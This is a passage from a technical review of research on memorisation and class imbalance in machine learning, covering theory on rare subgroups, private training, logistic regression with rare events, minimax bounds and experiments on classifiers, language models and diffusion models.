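Sagawa and colleagues gave every example noise that was independent of its label, so memorising the noise could not help. In *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Xu and Chen (2025) let the noise vary in different directions for different classes. Each input in their model has two patches, one containing a fixed feature vector for the class and the other containing this noise. They use gradient descent to train a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same filters to both patches, until it fits the training labels.

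For two classes j and k, let O(k, j) be the average squared dot product between a random noise vector from class k and one from class j. It measures how far the two kinds of noise overlap. With n_k and n_j training examples, the condition for useful memorisation depends on what the paper calls the noise correlation ratio:

Γ = n_k O(k, k) / (n_j O(k, j)).

Suppose the noise in each class varies equally in 100 directions, and two classes share 10 of them. Then O(k, k) is 100 and O(k, j) is 10, so with equal class sizes the ratio is 10. If all classes had the same noise, the ratio would be 1. The theorem bounds the error on class k's long-tailed examples by a sum of terms exp(−cL²Γ), one for each other class, where c is an unspecified constant and L measures how atypical the examples are. A high ratio therefore guarantees a low error on these examples, even if the fixed feature is weak. A second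 ratio compares the strength of the fixed feature with the noise. When this ratio is high, the network is accurate on the class as a whole. If both ratios are low, the error stays above some constant however well the network fits its training data.

Here, "long-tailed" refers to examples whose noise strongly activates the trained network's filters for their own class, not to members of a rare cluster. This definition partly builds in the benefit, because it selects examples on which the correct class already gets a high score. The model has no hidden subgroups, although a class made up of several clusters would also have its own pattern of variation. Quadratic discriminant analysis used such patterns in the three-cluster mixture.

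The ratio falls as n_j grows, so adding examples of another class weakens the guarantee for class k. If the other class in the example above had ten times as many examples, the ratio would fall from 10 to 1. Xu and Chen suggest this explains why undersampling succeeded in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. But the upper bound on the error rises while the error itself may not, and their model has no spurious feature. Their result is closer to that of Mor and Carmon, in which extra majority examples add noise to a linear classifier. In the Teacher-Mixture model, by contrast, extra majority examples can help the minority because the two groups have similar labelling rules.

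Xu and Chen tested the theory on synthetic data with five classes, 1,000 dimensions and 100 training examples per class. When Γ was high, test accuracy was nearly optimal even with a feature strength close to zero. When only the noise was informative, enlarging all classes together did not change accuracy much, as expected, because the ratio depends on the classes' relative sizes.

In tests on real images, each training example received a score for how much removing it reduced the overall variation in its class. High-scoring digits in MNIST looked scrawled, and high-scoring images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, showed objects that were hard to classify. Removing high-scoring images lowered test accuracy more than removing the same share of low-scoring ones. This agrees with the theory, but it would also happen if unusual images were less redundant, as Feldman's account predicts.

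### How private training affects atypical examples

Differential privacy limits how much one training example can affect the trained model. At each training step, the standard method, DP-SGD, computes each example's gradient, the change in the weights that would best fit that example. It shrinks any gradient longer than a set length (clipping), then adds random noise to the combined update. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, worked out how DP-SGD affects the network and data model of Xu and Chen.

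They also define the tail by atypicality rather than frequency. An example is in the tail if its noise aligns strongly with the weights of a network trained without privacy. They then examine how a private network performs on such examples. Under this definition, a rare subgroup whose members all look alike does not necessarily count as long-tailed.

Clipping slows memorisation. In the theory, it multiplies the growth of a filter's response to an example's noise by a factor

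Λ = C/(‖u‖ + ‖A‖),

where C is the clipping threshold, ‖u‖ is the strength of the class's fixed feature, and ‖A‖ is the overall size of its noise. Classes with more varied examples have a smaller Λ, so clipping slows their learning more. The random noise added to the updates then disturbs whatever alignment has built up. It also leaves a training loss that further training cannot remove, and the bound on this loss is higher for classes with fewer examples.

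Both effects also weaken learning of the fixed feature, but by less, because the network has to learn only one direction to recognise it, whereas class-specific variation is spread over many. In the error bounds, privacy noise reduces the useful signal by an amount proportional to √(2 ln(2/δ)) for the fixed feature and √(d + L²) for atypical examples, where δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails and d is the number of dimensions. With d = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and a small L, these factors are about 3.3 and 32, so the reduction is about ten times as large for atypical examples if the feature and the noise have similar strength. Without privacy, the bound improves as examples become more atypical, but enough privacy noise removes this benefit.

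Zhang and colleagues conclude that private training harms long-tailed examples more than the rest. Their theorem compares two upper bounds, which isn't enough to show that one error is larger than the other, so the conclusion depends on their experiments. They trained networks with a privacy parameter ε of 8 (a smaller ε means stronger privacy). On synthetic data, private networks were nearly optimal when the fixed feature was strong but did badly when it was weak, no matter how informative the noise was. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ordinary training was about equally accurate on typical and atypical test images, while private training was clearly less accurate on the atypical ones. Ordinary networks did well on both kinds, so the gap can't be due only to atypical images being intrinsically harder.

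### Whether the memorised part recurs

These models disagree about memorisation because they make different assumptions about what a new member of the subgroup shares with the old ones. The smallest-norm calculation can be extended to show how much this matters. Suppose a rare subgroup has k training examples, and let r be the cosine between the noise vectors of any two members. If the classifier memorises all k equally, each training example gets a boost to its score from its own noise vector and a smaller one from the other k − 1. A new member gets only the smaller kind, from all k of them. The new member's boost, as a fraction of a training example's, is

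kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If r is zero, as in the model of Sagawa and colleagues, the fraction is zero however many examples there are. Memorising then does harm indirectly, because it lets the classifier fit the minority without learning the core feature. If r is 0.1, the fraction is 10% for a singleton, 53% for ten examples and 86% for 56, the number of waterbirds on land. Even a small overlap is therefore useful when several examples share it. For a singleton, the fraction depends only on r, which plays a role similar to the coupling in Feldman's theorem.

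Memorised features can also recur in new combinations, but the experiments in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* indicate that a network's ability to use these depends on its architecture.

Whether memorising rare examples helps depends on more than how many there are. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), an image network trained with a penalty that suppresses memorisation failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while larger classes sometimes improved and sometimes did not. The small classes appear to have depended on memorised details that recur in new images, although a penalty this strong may also have blocked some ordinary learning. By contrast, the large models that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds fitted all 56 training images of waterbirds on land but misclassified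 at least 42% of new ones.

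## Theory: how many minority examples any method needs

Some limits on minority error depend on the number of minority examples, and adding majority examples doesn't remove them. They are easiest to calculate for logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an example x belongs to the rare class as 1/(1 + e^(−α−β·x)). Training fits the intercept α and the slope β, which has one weight per feature.

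### Rare cases and the precision of the estimates

The variance of the coefficient estimates in logistic regression is the inverse of a sum over the training examples, where each example contributes π(1 − π) times a matrix of products of its features, and π is its probability of belonging to the rare class. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) uses this formula to explain why rare cases are more informative than common ones. A useful model gives rare cases a π closer to ½, where π(1 − π) is largest. When π is small everywhere, π(1 − π) is nearly equal to π, and the probabilities add up to the number of rare cases. The precision of the estimates therefore depends on the number of rare cases, however large the dataset is.

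Their example has 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war. In a model with only an intercept, the contributions add up to about 1,038. If half the pairs were at war, each observation would contribute ¼, so about 4,150 observations would give the same precision.

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved that if the rare class's share shrinks towards zero while its count n₁ grows, the variance of the coefficient estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/n₁. In a simulation, the dataset grew from 1,000 to 1 million examples, but the average number of rare cases grew only from 20 to 160. The slope's mean squared error fell by a factor of nine, roughly in line with the eightfold increase in rare cases.

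Most of the majority examples can therefore be discarded. Wang showed that discarding them loses no precision in the limit, as long as the remaining ones still far outnumber the rare cases and the intercept is corrected. If the features have only weak effects, keeping m majority examples per rare one multiplies the variance of the estimates by 1 + 1/m. Keeping five peaceful pairs per war would use 2% of King and Zeng's data and widen the standard errors by about 10%, while keeping 1% of the data would widen them by about 23%. *Optimal Downsampling for Imbalanced Classification with Generalized Linear Models* (2024) extends the analysis to a wider family of models and gives a way to choose how many examples to keep by weighing precision against computation.

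### Owen's theorem: only the average counts

Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, held the set of rare examples fixed and let the majority class grow without limit. The intercept then falls towards minus infinity because the rare class's share approaches zero, but the slope converges to a finite value that depends on the rare examples only through their average feature vector.

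The reason lies in two equations that every fitted logistic regression satisfies. Over the whole training set, the fitted probabilities add up to the number of rare examples, and the feature vectors weighted by those probabilities add up to the sum of the rare feature vectors. As the majority grows, the fitted probabilities of the rare examples themselves approach zero, so nearly all of the weighted sum comes from the majority. Each majority example's probability is then close to e^(α+β·x). Dividing the second equation by the first cancels α and leaves

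x̄ = average of the majority's x, weighted by e^(β·x).

The slope reweights the majority so that its mean equals the rare class's mean, x̄. If the majority is Gaussian with mean μ₀ and standard deviation 1 in every direction, the slope is x̄ − μ₀.

The theorem requires that the majority have light tails and that some majority points lie on every side of x̄. It also assumes a fixed number of features, unlike the high-dimensional models in which a linear rule can fit every training label.

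The limit can be a good approximation at moderate imbalance. Owen fitted a logistic regression to 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active, and then replaced all 608 with a single point at their average. The intercept changed a lot, but the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.9999.

### Two rare clusters that cancel out

Suppose the majority follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of the rare class is centred at +4 and half at −4, each with the same spread. The rare average is also 0, so the slope is 0 and every example gets the same predicted probability, however many rare examples there are. A rule that predicts "rare" beyond ±2 would misclassify only 2.3% of the rare class and 4.6% of the majority.

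If 90% of the rare class is at +4 and 10% is at −4, its average is 3.2 and the slope is positive. The smaller cluster then scores below nearly all of the majority, so the model ranks its members as the least likely to be in the rare class.

The result is different if the clusters lie in different but not opposite directions from the majority. The table adds a case with two features and clusters at (4, 0) and (0, 4). It gives the distance between each cluster's average score and the majority's, in standard deviations of the score.

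| Position of the two rare clusters | Split of the rare class | First cluster | Second cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 50 to 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite | 90 to 10 | 4.0 | −4.0 |
| At right angles | 50 to 50 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| At right angles | 90 to 10 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

When the two clusters lie in opposite directions from the majority, no linear score can rank both above it, so the cause is limited capacity, as in the three-cluster mixture. When they lie at right angles, a linear score that weights both features equally would put each cluster 2.8 standard deviations above the majority, whatever the split, so the 0.4 comes from the training objective.

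Glasserman and Li (2021) proved in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* that many other linear classifiers have the same limit as logistic regression. The exceptions include AdaBoost's exponential loss, whose penalty for a rare example grows exponentially as its score falls. With this loss, the slope depends on more than the average of the rare examples. In the 90-to-10 case with clusters at right angles, it would put the clusters 3.4 and 2.2 standard deviations above the majority, but it would not help with clusters in opposite directions.

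Owen suggests fitting a separate logistic regression to each rare cluster and combining the predictions. This adds the capacity that a single logistic regression lacks, but each regression learns only from its own cluster's examples.

### A lower bound for every algorithm

To show that no method, however flexible, can make up for a shortage of minority examples, a theorem has to cover all algorithms. It also has to cover many possible distributions, because on a single known distribution, an algorithm that ignored the data and always returned the best classifier would do as well as possible. Theorists therefore use the minimax excess risk. An algorithm's excess risk is its expected test error minus the lowest error any classifier could have. The minimax excess risk is the lowest excess risk that any algorithm can guarantee across all the distributions considered.

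Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, studied this quantity for one feature between 0 and 1. They assumed only that each class's density is smooth, in the sense that it differs between two points by no more than the distance between them. The test data contain both classes equally. They proved that the minimax excess risk is at least

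1/(600 n_min^(1/3)),

where n_min is the number of minority training examples. The number of majority examples does not appear. Halving this floor takes eight times as many minority examples.

The proof relies on minority distributions that are hard to tell apart. The majority is spread evenly over the interval, which is divided into K bins. In each bin, the minority's density is slightly above the majority's in one half and slightly below it in the other. The best classifier predicts "minority" in the half where the minority is denser, but the majority data contain no information about which half that is.

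With 1,000 minority examples and ten bins, each bin holds about 100 examples. The tilt changes the expected split between the bin's two halves from 50–50 to about 50.6–49.4, while chance typically moves the count in each half by five. No algorithm can reliably detect the tilt, even given the majority's exact distribution. More bins would make the tilts harder to detect but would also reduce the error from missing them. The bound comes from setting the number of bins, K, near n_min^(1/3).

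### Why undersampling attains the rate

Chatterji and colleagues also proved that a very simple method has an excess risk of at most a constant times 1/n_min^(1/3). The method undersamples the majority to the size of the minority, divides the interval into K bins, where K is about n_min^(1/3), and predicts the more common label in each bin. This choice of K balances two errors. Wider bins blur the differences within them, which adds an error proportional to 1/K, while narrower bins contain fewer examples, so counting noise grows like √(K/n_min).

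Undersampling is therefore optimal here up to a constant factor. That factor can still matter, because knowing the majority's distribution exactly would remove about half the variance in the comparison within each bin.

### When majority data helps

Majority examples are more useful if the two groups share a labelling rule. In a second setting, Chatterji and colleagues let the groups have different distributions of x but the same probability of each label at any given x. They define the overlap τ as 1 minus the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any region. It is 0 for groups that never share a value of x and 1 for identical groups. The minimax excess risk is then at least

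1/(200 [(2 − τ) n_min + τ n_maj]^(1/3)).

The table evaluates this for 100 minority and 10,000 majority examples.

| Overlap τ | Quantity in square brackets | Lower bound relative to no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 299 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 1,190 | 55% |
| 1 | 10,100 | 27% |

Majority data starts to matter when the overlap τ is about n_min/n_maj, or 1% here. Chatterji and colleagues consider this much overlap unrealistic for real datasets, but they don't measure it. They also don't give an algorithm that benefits from overlap as much as the bound allows.

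Shared structure can help even when the groups don't overlap. If one linear rule labels both groups, an algorithm restricted to linear rules can learn it from the majority and apply it to the minority. Joint training helped the smaller group in the Teacher-Mixture model for a similar reason.

When the minority is a separate class, more majority data can reduce only part of the error. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) bounds the excess risk of methods that add resampled or synthetic minority examples. One part of the bound is the error expected from a balanced dataset of the same total size, which more majority data can reduce. The other part depends on how accurately the minority's distribution has been estimated, which only minority examples can improve.

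### Worst cases and real data

The distributions in the lower-bound proof are very different from those in a typical classification problem. In the ten-bin example, the classes are so similar that the best possible classifier has an error of 49.7%, only 0.3 percentage points better than guessing. With 1,000 minority examples, the theorem guarantees only that a method's error will be at least 0.017 points above the best possible. The theorem therefore describes how error can scale with n_min, but doesn't give a useful estimate of the error on a particular dataset.

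Assuming only smoothness also gives very pessimistic error rates when there are many features. The same balance between blurring and noise gives a rate of n_min^(−1/(d+2)) for d features, so with ten features, halving the error would take 4,096 times as many minority examples. Methods that learn faster than this must use additional structure in the data.

Chatterji and colleagues tested the prediction on 2,500 cat photographs and 500 dog photographs, using loss functions that gave dogs more weight. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about six percentage points, while adding only cats had little effect and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both in the original 5-to-1 ratio beat adding only dogs by less than two points. Accuracy also rose when the ratio stayed fixed, so the gain did not depend on making the classes more equal.

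Other benchmarks are less consistent with the worst case. In published results that Chatterji and colleagues compiled, undersampling came within about one percentage point of the best method's worst-group accuracy on CelebA. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, its worst-group accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 78.0% for the best method. At least on MultiNLI, the examples that undersampling discarded contained information that another method could use.

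### Faster rates for simpler models

Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2023), in *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification*, proved upper bounds on the excess balanced loss of models with limited capacity. These models are trained to minimize the balanced loss, which gives both classes equal weight. If n is the total number of examples and p is the rare class's share, the expected number of rare examples is np. Many earlier bounds were of order 1/(p√n), and the paper lowered this to 1/√(np), ignoring constants and logarithms.

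The improvement comes from bounding the variance more carefully. Only a share p of the examples contribute to the rare class's loss, so its average over the dataset fluctuates by about √(p/n), not 1/√n. Dividing by p to weight the class fully gives a bound of 1/√(np) instead of 1/(p√n). For a million examples and a rare share of 0.1%, the old bound is of order 1, which guarantees nothing, and the new one is about 0.03.

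Under a further condition, the rate improves to 1/(np), or 0.001 in this example. The condition holds for logistic regression with bounded features and weights, provided neither class is confined to a lower-dimensional slice of the feature space. In simulations with two features, the excess loss of logistic regression fell at about this rate, even as the rare class's share of the data shrank.

These guarantees compare a trained model with the best model of the same type. With two opposite rare clusters, logistic regression would quickly approach the best linear rule, but that rule would be useless.

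Nearest-neighbour classifiers avoid that limitation but need many neighbours. The balanced version predicts "rare" when the rare share among an example's k nearest neighbours exceeds p. Aghbalou and colleagues proved that it approaches the lowest possible balanced error if kp, the typical number of rare neighbours, grows faster than log n while k/n shrinks to zero. With a rare share of 0.1%, a neighbourhood of 100 examples contains a rare one about a tenth of the time. A neighbourhood of 10,000 contains about ten but may be too wide to isolate a small subgroup.

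### The cost of weighting a small group equally

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, calculated how limited data affects a linear regression that uses the same coefficients for two groups. A model is on the frontier if reducing either group's error, or the gap between the two errors, would increase at least one of the other two quantities. A developer picks a point on the frontier by weighting one group's squared error by λ and the other's by 1 − λ.

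Suppose the developer knows how the features vary in each group, and that they vary in the same way in both. With many more examples than features, the best estimator's expected excess loss is approximately

d[λ²σ₁²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²σ₂²/n₂],

where d is the number of features, and σ² and n are each group's noise variance and sample size. No estimator has a lower worst-case loss. Within this model, the worst case is also typical, because the loss is the same whatever the two groups' true coefficients are.

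With ten features, a noise variance of 1, and groups of 10,000 and 100 examples, the excess loss is about 0.001 if each group's weight matches its share of the data. If the groups are weighted equally, the excess loss is 0.025, and the smaller group's sample accounts for 99% of it. Giving a small group more weight to protect it therefore makes the result depend much more on that group's few examples.

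If the developer also has to estimate how the features vary, the error has a second term, proportional to (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) times the squared distance between the groups' coefficients. This term remains even if the outcomes contain no noise, and is zero if both groups have the same coefficients. When the groups differ greatly, Fallah and colleagues recommend collecting similar numbers of examples from each, even if the objective gives one group more weight.

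A small total loss can also hide larger changes in each group's loss. Near the chosen point on the frontier, an error in the coefficients usually lowers one group's loss and raises the other's, and these changes largely cancel in the weighted total. In a simplified case with large samples, Fallah and colleagues proved that each group has a lower loss than the developer intended in nearly half of all possible training sets, and that the other group's loss is then always higher than intended.

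## Controlled experiments on rarity, model size and removed examples

Experiments can test the theorems' predictions on trained models by changing how rare a subgroup is, how large the model is or which examples it learns from.

### Artificial data with planted rare cases

In *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts*, Weiss (1995) generated examples with five binary attributes, which have 32 possible combinations. In the parity task, the label depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. In the voting task, it depends on whether 1s outnumber 0s. Weiss made two of the combinations common, with a sixth of the data each, sixteen rare, with about 1% each, and the other fourteen intermediate. The two labels were equally frequent at every level of rarity.

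Weiss then trained decision trees, which classify an example by checking one attribute at a time. A tree can fit any labelling of 32 combinations, so limited capacity can't explain its errors. The table shows how often the trees misclassified combinations of each frequency. The trees had 1,000 training examples unless the row gives a smaller number.

| Task and difficulty | 16.7% of data each | 8.3% each | 4.2% each | 2.1% each | 1.0% each |
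|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 125 training examples | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 26.3% |
| Voting, 125 training examples | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 15% |
| Parity, one attribute hidden | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 85% |
| Parity, 5% noise in the attributes | 15.5% | 16.7% | 20.3% | 22.9% | 36.0% |
| Voting, 40% noise in the training labels | 0% | 0% | 10% | 17.5% | 36.3% |

The first two rows show the effect of sample size. A combination with a share of 1/96 is missing from a set of 125 random examples 27% of the time. On the parity task, the trees misclassified almost exactly 27% of the rarest combinations, because changing any one attribute reverses the label, which makes the most similar combinations misleading. On the voting task, similar combinations often have the same label, so the trees got some of the missing ones right. Feldman's theory makes an exception for such cases, where an algorithm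 can predict a subgroup's label from its neighbours.

Hiding an attribute, by contrast, causes errors that more data would not remove. Combinations that differ only in that attribute become indistinguishable, and in the parity task they always have opposite labels. A tree that minimises average error predicts the label of the more common combination and gets the rarer one wrong.

Noise in the attributes can make common examples look like rare ones. In Weiss's example, one combination is 100 times as common as another that differs in a single attribute and has the opposite label. If noise changes each attribute 2% of the time, the training set contains about two corrupted copies of the common combination for every real example of the rare one, so the tree learns the wrong label for the rare combination. Wrong training labels did much less damage, because they have to outnumber the correct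 ones within a combination to change what the tree learns. Even with 30% noise in the labels, the error on the rarest combinations in the voting task was only 10%.

Weiss also measured how much the rare combinations added to the overall error. With 5% attribute noise in both the training and test data, the parity error was 21.1%, compared with 20.1% when all 32 combinations were equally common. Most of these errors came from corrupted test examples. With the same noise in the training data alone, the error was 6.3% with rare combinations and zero without them. Weiss points out that noise hurt the rare combinations only because common ones were present, so this was an effect of relative rarity, whereas the failures with 125 examples came from absolute rarity.

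### Removing what a network memorised

Nobody can list the subgroups in a photograph dataset in advance, so in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang measured label memorisation to find the images whose labels a network could not predict from the rest of the data.

Measuring memorisation exactly would require retraining the network many times without each image, which means millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained networks on random subsets containing 70% of the data. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and 4,000 each for MNIST and for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. Each ImageNet photograph is in about 1,400 of the 2,000 subsets and missing from about 600. The difference in accuracy on that photograph between the two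 sets of networks estimates its memorisation value, with a standard error of at most 0.024. The same networks can be used to estimate the value for every other photograph, and to estimate how much a training image affects accuracy on a particular test image.

The estimate can differ from the exact value when an unusual image has a near-copy. Suppose two images resemble each other and nothing else in the dataset, and the network gets both right if it has trained on either. Removing one then doesn't change the network's accuracy on it, so its exact memorisation value is zero. But a subset that omits one image also omits the other about 30% of the time, so the estimated value is about 0.3.

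About 32% of the ImageNet training images had an estimated memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. Feldman and Zhang think the random images mattered less because most of them were easy and added nothing. The comparison does not isolate the effect of rare subgroups, because the memorised images also included ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

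Feldman and Zhang found more specific evidence in pairs of images. They looked for training images with a memorisation value of at least 0.25 that raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images helped | Share of test set | Helped by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.3% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.9% | 774 |
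| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.9% | 1,298 |

Most of the test images in these pairs depended on a single training image, as Feldman's theory predicts for subgroups with one training example. To check the effect directly, the researchers removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set, and retrained the network. Its accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points, and these test images accounted for 2.4 of them, so the removed images had helped almost only with the test images they resembled.

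Some of the pairs reflect how people assembled the datasets. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. Such pairs were particularly common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the pairs had smaller effects, and these were mostly similar-looking images from different sources.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that cut training time by a factor of 720. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal features, and retrained only the last layer on each random subset. This found 38 images with a memorisation value above 0.25, whereas retraining the whole network had found 18,099. The features had been trained on every image, including those missing from a given subset, and already placed memorised images close to others of the same class. The last layer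 could therefore classify an image correctly without training on it. Most of the memorisation was in the features, so retraining only the last layer misses it.

### Film reviews with frozen and fine-tuned models

Bolatov and colleagues tested whether a flexible model's advantage over a linear one comes from rare examples. They used 6,920 training sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews. Both models started from DistilBERT, a pretrained language model with 66 million parameters. For the linear model, they froze DistilBERT and trained only a linear classifier on its output, while for the flexible model they trained every layer. They then removed the sentences that the flexible model had memorised most, as measured by a fast approximation of the memorisation value, and trained both models on the rest.

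The linear model had the higher error throughout, and the gap narrowed only slightly as more sentences were removed. In the three-cluster mixture, by comparison, shortening the tail to 1 in 2,000 halves the gap between LDA and MDA. The gap on film reviews eventually lost statistical significance, but by then common kinds of sentence were being removed too, and both models were getting much worse.

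The result agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it. The two models differ in features as well as capacity, because training every layer adapts DistilBERT's features to film reviews, so the flexible model could do better on ordinary sentences too. The memorisation values also came from the flexible model, so the experiment removed the sentences that affected that model most, which could narrow the gap by itself. A comparison with randomly removed sentences, like the one for ImageNet, would have shown how much of the change came from the smaller training set.

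Bolatov and colleagues also tested whether too much capacity does harm, using 300 examples from the three-cluster mixture. They fitted up to 71 Gaussians per class, far more than the mixture needs. Nearly every version had zero training error. Test error tended to be lower when both classes had similar numbers of Gaussians. In a two-dimensional example, the boundary stayed close to the best one even with 30 Gaussians per class.

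### One task at several frequencies and model sizes

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, controlled both rarity and model size. They trained language models with about 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary text. Into this text they inserted examples of an artificial task. They chose 100 tokens at random and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. Each example had two of these tokens followed by an answer. In the comparison task, the answer was whether the first value was smaller than the second. In the modular addition task, the answer was the token for the last two digits of the sum.

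The researchers trained the models on half of the 10,000 ordered pairs of tokens and tested them on the other half, so a model that had only memorised its training pairs would fail. The task's frequency ranged from roughly 1,000 examples per training batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest rate, a full training run of about 50,000 batches contained only about 5,000 examples of the task.

Larger models learned the task at lower frequencies than smaller ones. They were also more accurate on the unseen pairs, so they had learned the hidden values and not just the training examples. In the modular addition task, only the larger models generalised, and only at the higher frequencies.

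Huang and colleagues explain this with a simpler model that learns several regression tasks at once. Each task needs its own features, and the model has room for N in total. They proved that the solution with the lowest average loss keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency times the feature's strength. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data, a rare task makes up 5%, and each task's features have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The utilities of the common task's first four features are 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the utility of the rare task's best feature is 0.05. A model with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, even with unlimited data, while a model with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature. The four-feature model could have learned four features of the rare task if it had trained on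 that task alone, so the failure comes from limited capacity and the training objective together.

After a small model trains on a rare example, updates from common examples undo most of what it learned before the next rare example arrives. In the simplest case, with one neuron and two unrelated tasks, G common updates in a row multiply the neuron's alignment with the rare task by about e^(−2ηG), where η is the step size. With η = 0.001 and 1,000 common updates, only about 14% of the alignment remains. A larger model has enough capacity to learn the common tasks almost completely, so its updates from those tasks become small and undo less of what it learned about the rare task.

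To separate forgetting from a lack of examples, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of rare examples the same but varied their spacing. They inserted one example in every batch, ten in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones raised the language models' loss on the task. In the simpler regression model, long gaps harmed small models much more than large ones.

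Huang and colleagues also compared the direction of the updates from ordinary text with the direction that would best improve the comparison task. In a model with 20 million parameters, the cosine between them fluctuated around an average of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.09. In a model with a billion parameters, it averaged almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02. These results fit the proposed mechanism, but random directions are also closer to perpendicular in larger models. The researchers did not reduce the interference while holding model size fixed, which would have been a more direct test. They regard their explanation as complementary to others, such as larger models learning more from each example.

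A model's accuracy on a rare task can fall below chance during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) trained small models on sequences that mostly followed a copying rule, mixed with rarer ones in which a different rule overrode it. This mixture was enough to make accuracy on the rarer sequences fall temporarily below chance. A model that applies the common rule everywhere gets these sequences wrong, so it scores worse on them than a model that guesses at random.

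### Suppressing memorisation during training

Huang and colleagues suggest that retaining individual examples helps a model learn a rare task. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* tests a related idea by making it harder for a network to retain details of individual images. The researchers gave each training image a random label in addition to its real one, and trained an extra output layer to predict the random label from the network's final features. Because the random label is unrelated to what the image shows, the extra layer can predict it only if the features retain details that identify the image. A penalty then changes the features to make these predictions fail.

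Without the penalty, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels on ImageNet. With the best penalty, the network's test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%. The gain disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the random labels after every pass through the data, so that the extra layer couldn't learn them. The gain therefore came from suppressing memorisation and not from another effect of the penalty.

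On CIFAR-100, by contrast, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy. The paper suggests that this dataset has too few images to reveal which features the members of a class share. It has 500 training images per class, compared with about 1,280 in ImageNet. The penalty also stopped helping when training used smaller subsets of ImageNet. Near-duplicates between the training and test images explain some of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100, since the penalty did less harm on a version without them.

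On ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with deliberately uneven class sizes, the penalty kept the network from learning classes with fewer than 80 images. But this penalty was ten times as strong as the best one for the full ImageNet, so the network might have learned some of those classes with a weaker one. The result is also about minority classes, so it doesn't show what would happen to a rare subgroup inside a large class.

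The extra layer measures whether the network's features identify a training image, even if other images would have been enough to predict its class. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation value instead measures whether the network needs to train on that image to classify it correctly, and the two measures had a correlation of only 0.08 on CIFAR-100. Applying the penalty to the last of 12 layers suppressed this identifying information there but did not remove it from the whole network, and the random labels became easier to predict from layers 2 to 6.

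### Why image generators copy common examples first

Classifiers memorise mainly unusual examples, but Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues found that diffusion models memorise typical examples more readily than unusual ones (*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, 2026). Diffusion models generate images or text by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. With enough training, they begin to reproduce their training examples.

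The researchers trained diffusion models on artificial strings from a grammar with four levels. At each level, every symbol expands into two others according to one of four rules. At one level, the researchers made some rules more common than others, so some strings were more typical than others. The training set had 20,000 distinct strings out of about 6.4 billion possible ones. At regular intervals during training, they generated 100,000 strings and recorded when each training string first appeared among them.

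The models reproduced strings sooner when the strings were built from common rules. Repetition cannot explain this, because each string was in the training set only once. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because there were so many possible strings that a model that had only learned the grammar would rarely produce a particular one. The models also copied parts of strings before whole ones, starting with the most common parts. Training sets with more rare material took longer to memorise.

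Around the time copying began, the models produced the most common rules too often and the rarer ones not often enough. A generator can therefore underrepresent rare features before it copies many complete examples. Stopping training when the test loss began to rise generally avoided this, but the interval was short, so a developer who saved the model infrequently could miss it.

The pattern was similar for portraits from CelebA. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as baldness or lipstick, to estimate how typical each portrait was. A model trained on 10,000 portraits reproduced the more typical ones earlier. Before it copied many portraits, it generated faces with unusually common combinations of attributes.

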